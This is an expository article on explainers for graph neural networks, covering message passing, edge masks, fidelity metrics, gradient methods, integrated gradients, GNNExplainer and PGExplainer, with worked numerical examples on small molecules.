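# Learned explainers for graph neural networks and whether they can be trusted

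## Graph neural networks, masks and faithful explanations

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges between them, usually with a list of numbers, called features, for each node. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, banks use them to look for fraud in payment networks, and websites use them to recommend friends. A GNN outputs a prediction without an explanation, so researchers have built explainers, which are procedures that pick out the nodes, edges or features that a prediction seems to depend on. Gradient methods take the derivative of the network's output with respect to each part of the input. Learned explainers instead adjust a set of weights over the graph, or train a second neural network to output such weights, until the highly weighted part of the graph is enough to reproduce the original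 prediction.

The target model is the GNN whose predictions need explaining. Usually it has already been trained, and its weights stay fixed while the explainer works. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach post hoc. Self-interpretable models contain their own explanation module and are trained together with it.

### Message passing on a small molecule

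Nitromethane has seven atoms and six bonds. Its carbon atom is bonded to three hydrogens and a nitrogen, and the nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens. *Graph Data Modeling* (2025), a primer on graphs for chemical data, describes how chemists turn a molecule into a graph, with atoms as nodes and covalent bonds as edges. Each node needs a starting vector of features. A simple one has four slots, for carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, with a 1 in the slot for the atom's element and 0s elsewhere. Carbon starts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and oxygen as (0, 0, 0, 1).

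A GNN works in layers, and Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer into three computations. The network first computes a message along every edge from the current vectors of the two nodes at its ends. Each node then aggregates the messages that arrive from its neighbours, for instance by adding or averaging them. Finally the network combines this aggregate with the node's own vector and so obtains the node's new vector. In symbols, with h for a node's vector and u for any neighbour of node v:

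- message: m(u,v) = MSG(h(u), h(v))
- aggregate: M(v) = AGG of all m(u,v)
- update: new h(v) = UPDATE(h(v), M(v))

Suppose each message is the neighbour's vector, and aggregating and updating are both addition. After one layer, the carbon atom's vector is (1, 3, 1, 0), the sum of its own vector and those of three hydrogens and a nitrogen. Its oxygen entry is still 0 because no oxygen is bonded to it. The nitrogen, which is bonded to the carbon and both oxygens, now has the vector (1, 0, 1, 2). In the second layer, the carbon adds the nitrogen's new vector and three hydrogen vectors, each now (1, 1, 0, 0), to its own. The result is (5, 6, 2, 2), and the last entry comes from the two oxygens two bonds away.

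Real GNNs apply matrices of trained weights and a non-linear function between these steps, which makes the vectors harder to read as counts of atoms. A GNN with k layers still gathers information from nodes up to k steps away, as Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*. To predict something about one node, such as the charge on an atom, a final classifier or regression layer takes that node's last vector. To predict something about the whole molecule, such as whether it causes mutations, the network first pools the vectors of all nodes into one, by averaging them or taking the maximum in each slot, and passes the result to the classifier.

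The limited reach helps an explainer because it leaves fewer nodes and edges to consider. Ying and colleagues build on the fact that a node's computation graph, the nodes and edges within its range, fully determines the prediction for that node. With a one-layer GNN, a faithful explanation of a prediction about nitromethane's carbon could not mention oxygen. For a prediction about the whole molecule, however, every atom and bond is a candidate.

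### Masks and explanation subgraphs

Most learned explainers produce a mask, a set of weights that controls how much of each part of the input the target model receives. An edge mask has one weight per edge. If the weight on nitromethane's carbon–nitrogen bond is 1, messages cross the bond at full strength. At 0.4 they cross at 40% strength, and at 0 nothing crosses. A node mask weights whole atoms, and a feature mask weights slots of the feature vectors. A feature mask could, for example, blank out the oxygen slot in every atom's vector without changing the bonds.

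*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), classifies masks by the values they may take. Soft masks take any value between 0 and 1, so they can be optimised by gradient descent, but they create a problem the survey calls "introduced evidence". If a target model was trained on bonds that are either present or absent, its response to a bond weighted 0.4 may reflect how unusual that input is. Hard masks, which the survey calls discrete, avoid this problem by allowing only 0 and 1. Gradient descent can't optimise them directly, so the explainer has to search or sample instead. A common compromise is to sample weights from a distribution that pushes them close to 0 or 1 while keeping a usable gradient.

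A soft mask over hundreds of edges is too hard for a person to read, so the explainer, or whoever runs it, keeps only the edges above a threshold or the top few in the ranking. These edges form the explanation subgraph, and somebody has to choose its size. On artificial graphs with a known answer, Ying and colleagues set it to the size of that answer, and on real data they set the limit at 10.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

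An explanation subgraph can look right and still misdescribe the target model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper is about language models, but the graph literature has since adopted its terms. It illustrates the danger with a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on. A convincing but false explanation leaves the judge worse off than no explanation at all.

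A GNN examined in *GNNInterpreter* (2022) shows how an explanation can look right without being faithful. The network classified artificial graphs by the small pattern, or motif, that they contained, with an accuracy of 0.9964, and one class was defined by a motif named House-X. To test a suspicion that the network relied on a simpler feature of House-X, the paper tried eight other motifs with the same feature. All eight belonged in the class "Others", but the network gave each a high probability of being House-X. An explainer that outlined the complete House-X motif would therefore be wrong about this network, which needs much less, even though the outline would satisfy anyone who knows how the dataset was made. A faithful explanation would look like a mistake to the same person because it would leave out part of the motif.

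Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Answers supplied by people are also a poor standard, because they reflect what the model ought to do, and an explainer should account for the model's errors as well as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input.

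Only indirect tests remain. The usual one erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. This test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg point out but do not endorse. It does not always hold for graphs. As Ying and colleagues observe, an edge sometimes matters only because another path closes a cycle with it, and then scoring each edge separately cannot express what the network responds to.

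### Fidelity and its signs

On graphs the erasure test goes by the name of fidelity, and it comes in two directions. Let p(·) be the probability that the target model gives to one fixed class, the class it predicted for the full graph G. Then:

- Fid+ = p(G) − p(G without the explanation subgraph). High is good: the prediction collapses once the important part is gone.
- Fid− = p(G) − p(explanation subgraph alone). Low is good: the important part by itself keeps the prediction up.

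Replacing the methyl group of nitromethane with a ring of six carbons gives nitrobenzene, which has 14 bonds. In a hypothetical example, a GNN gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic, and two explainers each select two bonds. One selects the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and the other selects two neighbouring bonds of the ring. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

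| Selected bonds | p without them | Fid+ | p with them alone | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 |
| Two ring bonds | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

The nitrogen–oxygen bonds score better on both measures. Fid− is negative when the target model is more confident given the subgraph alone than given the full graph.

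Neither number means much without the size of the selection, because an explainer that keeps the whole graph gets a perfect Fid− of 0 without explaining anything. Yuan and colleagues therefore report fidelity alongside sparsity, the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. Both selections above have a sparsity of 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. The survey recommends comparing explainers only at equal sparsity. Fidelity scores also need to be compared with chance. When Yuan and colleagues selected parts of the graph at random on one artificial dataset, at a sparsity of 0.7, Fid+ still averaged 0.49.

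Published fidelity figures need to be compared with care because papers use different names and formulas. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) calls Fid+ "fidelity" and pairs it with "inverse fidelity", which reverses the subtraction in Fid− so that higher is better. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) treats Fid+ as measuring whether an explanation is necessary and Fid− as measuring whether it is sufficient, which matches how the two are calculated. However, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fid+.

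Some papers also count only changes in the predicted class, so in a two-class problem a fall in its probability from 0.90 to 0.55 counts as no change. Others score against the true label, which reintroduces the human-supplied answer that Jacovi and Goldberg object to. All versions run the target model on damaged graphs that may be unlike anything in its training data, so its output may mean little.

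### Tests with a planted answer

Most early evaluations instead built graphs for which the right explanation seemed obvious. Ying and colleagues made BA-Shapes from a 300-node Barabási–Albert network, a random network in which well-connected nodes tend to attract further connections. They attached 80 five-node "house" motifs to randomly chosen nodes, then added some random edges as noise. The GNN has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one. The explanation for a house node should be its house. Tree-Cycles is built the same way from a binary tree and 80 six-node rings, and the GNN has to distinguish ring nodes from tree nodes.

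*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) added BA-2motifs, a dataset for predictions about whole graphs. It has 800 graphs according to the paper's text and 1,000 according to its table. Half contain a house motif and half a five-node ring, and the motif determines the graph's class. The nodes in all three datasets have no informative features, so a GNN can succeed only by using the graph structure.

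The standard real dataset in these papers, which they call MUTAG, consists of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. It has no planted explanation, so researchers take one from chemistry, where carbon rings bearing the groups NO2 or NH2 are known mutagens. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when their explainer marked the carbon ring along with those groups. A year later, Luo and colleagues noticed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they treated only NO2 and NH2 as correct and counted the ring as an error by the same explainer. Their reason concerns the data, and nobody can tell from the molecules alone whether a particular GNN uses the ring.

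Both papers score explainers on such data as edge classifiers. Edges inside the motif are positive, all others are negative, and the mask weights are the scores. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn motif edge has a higher weight than a randomly drawn edge from outside the motif. In nitrobenzene, with the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds as the correct answer, there are 2 × 12 = 24 such pairs. If an explainer ranks one of these bonds first but puts three ring bonds above the other, it orders 12 + 9 = 21 of the pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. Random weights give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. On MUTAG, Luo and colleagues compute the AUC for mutagenic molecules only, since the others have no motif to find.

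AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold or choice of size, but once the weights exist, its calculation doesn't involve the target model. Li and colleagues therefore classify agreement with a human-defined answer as a measure of plausibility. It is evidence about faithfulness only if the GNN learned the planted rule. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a dataset where the GNNs seem not to have done so. The planted motifs were stars, and when the researchers ran their trained networks on the stars alone, the stars did not account for what the networks used. Bare stars are also unusual inputs, so this evidence is less direct than it looks. When an explainer misses a planted motif, the fault may lie with the explainer or the GNN, and *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, concludes that a plausibility score cannot distinguish between the two.

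In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) still find no consensus on what makes a graph explanation good. They drop planted answers altogether because they argue that an explanation should accurately reflect the model's behaviour, not the label a person had in mind.

### Two claims about learned explainers

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues claim that explainers that involve training tend to capture the relation between a model's inputs and its predictions better than those that don't, such as gradient methods. They also claim that explainers that involve training are "less trustable when the learning procedures introduce additional black-boxes". They give no measurements for either claim.

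One reason to expect the first claim to hold is that a learned explainer is trained on something close to what Fid− measures. It repeatedly runs the target model on masked graphs and keeps what preserves the prediction, whereas a gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input. A learned explainer's good Fid− score is therefore partly a result of its training.

The second claim applies most strongly when the explainer is itself a neural network, because its choice of edges then also needs explaining. Li and colleagues call it a paradox that XGNN, which trains a graph generator to explain a GNN, uses one black box to explain another. Both claims can be true of the same explainer, since the edges it selects may reproduce the target model's output even when that model relied on something else.

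## Gradient scores and masks optimised for one prediction

Learned explainers and gradient methods both rely on derivatives of the target model, although Yuan and colleagues' first claim contrasts the two. The simplest gradient methods take derivatives at the full graph and report them as scores. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses derivatives to adjust a mask over hundreds of runs of the target model, then reports the mask.

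### The slope of a score

An edge is either present or absent, so a gradient method first gives it a weight w that multiplies its messages, then differentiates with respect to w. In an ordinary graph, w = 1. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines the edge gradient as the derivative of the model's output with respect to w at w = 1. It compares this gradient with occlusion, which deletes the edge and records how much the output falls.

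The toy network from the previous section shows how gradient and occlusion can differ. With a weight w on nitromethane's carbon–nitrogen bond, the carbon atom's vector after two layers is (4 + w², 6, 2w, 2w), which equals (5, 6, 2, 2) at w = 1. If the class score is the last entry, the gradient is 2 and deleting the bond lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the two methods agree. If the score is the first entry, the gradient is again 2, but deleting the bond lowers the score only from 5 to 4. The first entry contains w² because the carbon's own message crosses the bond in the first layer and returns in the second. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that gradient and occlusion agree in a linear GNN if each layer has its own copy of the edge weight.

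The same derivative works for node features. In an early study, *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) scored inputs by their squared gradients, a method called sensitivity analysis. They also tried guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. They tested both on a simulated epidemic in which a sick person infects neighbours over any "non-virtual" edge unless the neighbour is immune. When they asked why a healthy person became infected, sensitivity analysis gave a high score to that person's own initial state, because someone sicker at the start would be sicker at the end. This score correctly describes the network's gradient but doesn't explain the infection. Guided backpropagation found the sick neighbour but gave very little importance to the edge connecting the two people.

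Baldassarre and Azizpour also warned that edges without features receive no gradient, even when the connection itself matters. Edge weights solve that problem, but they require the target model to accept values that were absent from its training.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM comes from image recognition and, on graphs, scores nodes. It works on the vectors that the nodes have after the last message-passing layer. For each slot k of those vectors it averages the derivative of the class score over all nodes, which gives a weight g(k). Then

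score of a node = ReLU(sum over k of g(k) × the node's value in slot k),

where ReLU turns negative values into 0. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) was already using it to highlight atoms in molecules.

Suppose the toy network's class score is the sum of the oxygen entries of all seven atoms in nitromethane after two layers. The weight g is then 1 for the oxygen entry and 0 for the others, so each atom's Grad-CAM score is its own oxygen entry. The scores are 4 for the nitrogen, 3 for each oxygen, 2 for the carbon and 0 for the hydrogens. The nitrogen scores highest, even though the network counts only oxygen, because the nitrogen has collected messages from both oxygen atoms.

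Yuan and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic assumption that the final vectors reflect the importance of the input nodes. They add that Grad-CAM cannot explain predictions about single nodes. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) adds up Grad-CAM values from layers 1, 3 and 7 of a network, so vectors with less mixing also count. It also drops the ReLU, so negative contributions stay visible.

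### Where the slope misses a removal

A bond's gradient can be zero even when deleting the bond would change the model's score, a problem usually called saturation. The gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes in the bond's weight near 1, while deleting the bond takes the weight from 1 to 0. If a model's score is min(1, 2w), where w is the weight of one bond, the score stays at 1 for every weight above 0.5. The gradient at w = 1 is therefore 0, but deleting the bond lowers the score from 1 to 0.

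Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of the same shape to show that gradients violate a requirement they call sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from a reference input in a single feature, and the two predictions differ, that feature receives a non-zero score.

A slope can also overstate an effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1. A common variant of the gradient method multiplies the slope by the input, so it gives x a score of 10.1, although setting x to 0 would lower the output by only 0.1.

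Ying and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for graphs, because the gradient with respect to a discrete edge can be very large, but only over a very small interval. They conclude that gradient methods are unsuitable for explaining GNNs. However, the only gradient method they tested was the plain derivative of the loss at the full graph. They did not test integrated gradients, which already existed and was designed to deal with saturation.

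### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x. For input i the score is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x(i) dt,

where F is the model's output and t is the position along the line. In the one-bond model above, the baseline is w = 0. The slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the bond's score is 1, which is the full effect of deleting it.

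Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps, and completeness can be used to check whether there were enough. With five evenly spaced steps, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the scores in the one-bond model add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total.

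They also applied the method to a graph network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target. In one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. The identical scores would have looked wrong to a chemist, but they led to the discovery of this property of the model.

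The choice of baseline affects every score. *WOMBAT* (2026), a molecular benchmark, sets all features to 0 because each of its networks then predicts that no pattern is present. Not every model has such a neutral input, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends always reporting the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had presented the straight path as the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, though integrated gradients is unique under other sets of axioms.

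On a graph, the path also runs through inputs that don't exist, such as a molecule whose bonds are all at 40% strength. For this reason, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) consider the original method ill-suited to graphs. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, they report that their graph-based version highlighted important features better on three real datasets.

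### Two redundant groups

Saturation is harder to handle when two parts of a graph do the same job. Suppose a molecule contains two chemical groups, either of which is enough for a GNN to call it mutagenic. Let a1 and a2 be 1 if the group is present and 0 if it is absent, and let

score = min(1, a1 + a2).

Both groups are present, so the score is 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use this function to show that gradients and single deletions fail in the same way.

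**Gradients give 0 and 0.** The sum is 2, which is in the flat region, so a small change in either input has no effect. The zeros are also correct for deleting one group, which would leave the score at 1. But an irrelevant hydrogen atom would also get 0, whereas deleting both groups takes the score to 0. Occlusion makes a discrete change, but it also gives 0 and 0 because it deletes one group at a time.

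**Integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5.** With an empty baseline, both inputs rise together and the model's score climbs until each reaches 0.5, so each group has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path. The two attributions add up to the correct total of 1. But a reader can't tell from them that either group alone would have been enough, and could easily conclude that losing one would halve the model's score. If the baseline already contains one of the groups, both attributions are 0.

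**A mask with a size penalty keeps one group.** The explainer searches for the smallest selection that keeps the score at 1, and one group is enough. The selection is sufficient, with a perfect Fid− of 0. Its Fid+ is also 0, the worst possible result here, because the other group keeps the score at 1 when the selected one is removed. The mask doesn't show that the dropped group contributed to the sum, and nothing in the target model determines which group is kept.

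Changing the rule while keeping both groups present shows what each method can detect:

| Rule | Score after deleting one group | Gradient for each | Integrated gradients for each | Smallest sufficient mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, a1 + a2) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | One group |
| Each adds half: (a1 + a2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| Both are needed: a1 × a2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Both |

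Integrated gradients gives the same answer for all three rules, and the mask only separates the first rule from the other two. Only the plain gradient distinguishes all three. It also correctly predicts the effect of deleting one group here, because each score changes linearly as one group's weight falls from 1 to 0. So the plain gradient can be the most informative method in other cases, even though it fails on saturation.

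Redundancy of this kind also occurs in trained GNNs. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examined a network trained on BA-Shapes, the artificial graph with planted houses. For nodes at the left shoulder of a house, the network nearly always predicted the right class from the whole house, and also from the square or the triangle alone.

### What GNNExplainer optimises

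GNNExplainer starts from a question about information: which small subgraph tells us most about the target model's prediction? Ying and colleagues measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With Y for the predicted class and G_S for a candidate subgraph, the aim is to maximise

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. The target model is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and maximising mutual information means minimising H(Y | G_S), the model's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph.

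This objective rewards certainty about any class, even one the GNN did not predict. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.80 probability of being mutagenic. One subgraph raises this probability to 0.90, for an entropy of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). Another lowers it to 0.02, for an entropy of 0.10. The second subgraph has the lower entropy, although it supports the opposite prediction.

The version that Ying and colleagues run in practice therefore fixes a class c, normally the one the model predicted for the full graph, and minimises the cross-entropy

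−log p(c | masked graph).

This is 0.11 for the first subgraph and 3.91 for the second, so the first now scores better. Ying and colleagues say the modification is for users who want to know why the model predicted a particular class. The modified objective is not equivalent to the original, so "maximises mutual information" only loosely describes what the program does.

### From subgraphs to a trainable mask

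Nitrobenzene has 14 bonds, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible selections of bonds, which a computer could try one by one. A graph with 100 edges has about 10³⁰ possible selections, which is too many to try. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026), which uses GNNExplainer on a control system, formulates the task with a yes-or-no variable for every edge and every feature of every node. Like the original method, it then lets those variables take any value between 0 and 1.

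Ying and colleagues justify this step by treating the explanation as a random subgraph in which each edge is present independently, with its own probability. They run the model once on the average graph, whose edge weights are these probabilities, instead of averaging the model's uncertainty over many random subgraphs. The justification assumes convexity, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. They rely instead on experiments in which they found good explanations.

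A soft mask can keep the prediction high even when many of the subgraphs it represents would not, as the two redundant groups show. If each group is present with probability 0.5, the average graph has weights 0.5 and 0.5, and its score is min(1, 1) = 1. But a quarter of the random subgraphs contain neither group and have a score of 0.

GNNExplainer keeps each edge's weight between 0 and 1 by training an unrestricted number M for the edge and passing it through the sigmoid function, σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^−M). An M of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, while 3 gives about 0.95 and −3 about 0.05. The explainer multiplies each edge by its weight before passing the graph to the target model.

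A second set of weights can mask features. GNNExplainer replaces masked values with values drawn at random from those the feature takes in the data, because setting them to 0 would be misleading when 0 is informative, for example when it means that an atom is not oxygen.

### The penalties and the training loop

Without a penalty on size, a mask that keeps everything would often do well. He, Rafiey and colleagues give the form of the loss that most implementations use:

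loss = −log p(c | masked graph) + λ × (sum of edge weights) + β × (average entropy of the edge weights).

The λ term penalises large masks. The β term uses entropy differently, to measure how far a weight is from 0 or 1. For a weight ω, the entropy is −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω), which is 0 when ω is 0 or 1 and 0.69 when ω = 0.5.

In the two-group example, the size penalty alone doesn't determine whether to keep one group or half of each. The values below are for λ = β = 0.1, with the score treated as a probability.

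| Weights of the two groups | Score | Prediction term | Size term | Entropy term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

Keeping the other group instead gives the same loss of 0.10. The mask's random starting values determine which of the two solutions the search reaches.

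GNNExplainer minimises the loss in a loop:

1. It sets the mask to random values.
2. It runs the target model on the masked graph and calculates the loss.
3. It works backwards through the target model to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each M.
4. It moves each M a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then returns to step 2.

Ying and colleagues repeat this 100 to 300 times for each explanation, so explaining all 4,337 molecules in the MUTAG dataset takes at least 433,700 runs of the target model.

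For nitrobenzene, GNNExplainer trains 14 numbers for the bonds and, if required, a few more for the features, but no second neural network. The next molecule gets a new mask with new random values. The warning about "additional black-boxes" therefore applies less to GNNExplainer than to methods such as PGExplainer, which trains one network to produce masks for many graphs. A reader who wants to know why GNNExplainer kept a particular bond can inspect the loss and rerun the search. However, Yuan and colleagues caution that explanations made one at a time may lack a global view of the model.

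### Cutting out the subgraph

The loop ends with a list of weights, which GNNExplainer then turns into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues look for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the required size. They then keep only the connected piece that contains the node in question or, for a prediction about a whole graph, the largest connected piece. The loop runs the target model only on the weighted graph, so the model's prediction for the final subgraph may differ.

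GNNExplainer's training is meant to find a subgraph that preserves the target model's prediction. On BA-Shapes, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that in 19% of cases the subgraph it cut out led the model to predict a different class from the original one. For nodes at the top of a house, with the threshold parameter set to 6, the share was 66%.

They also objected to the usual practice of setting the explanation's size to that of the planted answer, which nobody would know in a real application. When they raised the setting from 6 to 20, the share of correct edges that GNNExplainer recovered for top nodes rose from 65% to 98%, but the explanation was larger. They recommend running the target model on the final subgraph and moving on to the next-best explanation if the predicted class has changed. *MPGE* (2026), an explainer for molecules, includes such a check. It ranks the edges by their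 optimised weights and then tests a series of hard masks in that order.

Part of the mismatch comes from the "introduced evidence" of fractional weights. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as a critical flaw of mask optimisation and proposes training a substitute model that can handle such weights. The substitute makes the gradients more reliable but adds another model between the explanation and the original GNN.

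In many GNNs, giving an edge a weight of exactly 0 also has a different effect from deleting it. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so that each counts for a third. Deleting two of the edges makes the remaining message count in full, whereas a mask that only silences those two messages leaves the remaining one at a third. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that the version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, silences messages. Cutting out the subgraph afterwards deletes edges.

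They removed the edges ranked highest by this version in both ways, for 11 combinations of dataset and GNN type. In seven of them, the two kinds of removal had measurably different effects on the class score. They treat this result as exploratory because repeated runs of GNNExplainer often disagreed. The two kinds of removal are identical in GNNs that add up unweighted messages, as the toy network does.

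### Following outputs with gradients

The one-bond model with the score min(1, 2w) shows the advantage of running the target model on altered graphs. The gradient at w = 1 is 0, so a method that reports only the gradient gives the bond a score of 0. If GNNExplainer starts near w = 1, the gradient of its prediction term is also 0, but its size penalty pushes the weight down, and it reruns the model as the weight changes. Once the weight falls below 0.5, the score drops and the prediction term pushes the weight back up. The search settles near 0.5, which shows that the model needs the bond.

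GNNExplainer's search still depends on gradients at every step. He, Rafiey and colleagues show that in a one-layer linear network, GNNExplainer without its penalties only checks the sign of each edge's gradient. In such a network, raising an edge's weight either always increases the score of the predicted class, so the best weight is 1, or always decreases it, so the best weight is 0. Deeper networks need not meet this condition, but He, Rafiey and colleagues found that it holds "surprisingly often in practice".

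A linear example shows what this loses. Suppose three edges contribute +2, +0.1 and −1 to a score of 1.1, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.75. Without penalties, the best mask keeps the first two edges at full weight and drops the third. The two kept edges get the same weight even though one matters 20 times as much as the other, a difference that the gradients 2, 0.1 and −1 would have shown exactly. Dropping the third edge removes evidence against the prediction, so the probability rises to 0.89, for a Fid− of −0.14. With a size penalty, an edge that contributes nothing also gets weight 0, so a reader can't tell it from the edge that contributed −1. He, Rafiey and colleagues note that rerunning GNNExplainer with a different target class can reveal such negative evidence.

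GNNExplainer's advantage is also smaller over integrated gradients than over a single gradient. Both methods run the target model on many partly weighted graphs, typically 20 to 300 times for integrated gradients and 100 to 300 times for GNNExplainer. Integrated gradients follows a fixed line from the baseline to the full graph and divides the total change in the model's output among the inputs. GNNExplainer follows whichever path lowers its loss, looking for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Its mask therefore shows more directly which edges are sufficient, but in the case of the two redundant groups, integrated gradients is the method that credits both.

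## One network that explains many predictions

GNNExplainer starts with a new random mask for every molecule, so explaining one nitro compound doesn't help it explain the next. PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one small neural network on many predictions. The trained network then outputs a mask for a new graph in a single pass. Researchers call this amortisation, because the computation used in training is spread across all later explanations.

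Using one explainer network for many predictions reduces the computation needed for each explanation. It arguably also makes the explanations more faithful, although the explainer is itself a black box.

### From node vectors to edge weights

PGExplainer takes its input from inside the target model. It runs the target model on the full graph and records the vector z that each node has after the last message-passing layer. For the edge between nodes i and j, it joins the two nodes' vectors end to end and passes them to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network that here outputs a single number w:

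- for a prediction about a whole graph: w(i,j) = MLP([z(i); z(j)])
- for a prediction about node v: w(i,j) = MLP([z(i); z(j); z(v)])

The second version includes node v because an edge can matter for one node's prediction but not for another's. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, each node vector had 20 entries and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units. For predictions about whole graphs, the MLP therefore had about 2,700 trainable parameters, regardless of how many edges a graph had.

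The value w can be any positive or negative number, like the M that GNNExplainer trains for each edge. PGExplainer adds random noise before turning it into a weight. For each edge it draws a number ε between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and computes

edge weight = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + w) / τ),

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a setting called the temperature. At ε = 0.5 the two logarithms cancel, which leaves σ(w/τ):

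| w | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A lower temperature moves the weights closer to 0 and 1. Other values of ε can outweigh w. At ε = 0.9 and τ = 1, for example, the edge with w = −2 gets a weight of 0.55. An edge with w = 2 gets a weight above 0.5 in 88% of draws, whatever the temperature. As τ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 in those draws and 0 in the rest. At higher temperatures the weight changes smoothly with w, so gradient descent can adjust the MLP.

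Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 5 to 2 during training because they found that nearly discrete graphs can make the MLP harder to train. At ε = 0.5, an edge with w = 2 has a weight of only 0.60 at the start of training and 0.73 at the end. The target model therefore runs on many fractional edges, and its responses to them may be the "introduced evidence" that Yuan and colleagues describe.

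### Training the explainer

PGExplainer runs the target model on the weighted graph and compares the output with the original prediction. It uses the cross-entropy over all classes:

loss = −sum over classes c of p(c | full graph) × log p(c | weighted graph).

The total adds up this loss for all training graphs and for several random draws per graph. GNNExplainer's prediction term, −log p(c | masked graph), uses only the predicted class, and the difference matters when a mask makes the target model more confident. For a molecule with an original probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic, the two losses are:

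| Probability on the weighted graph | GNNExplainer's prediction term | PGExplainer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

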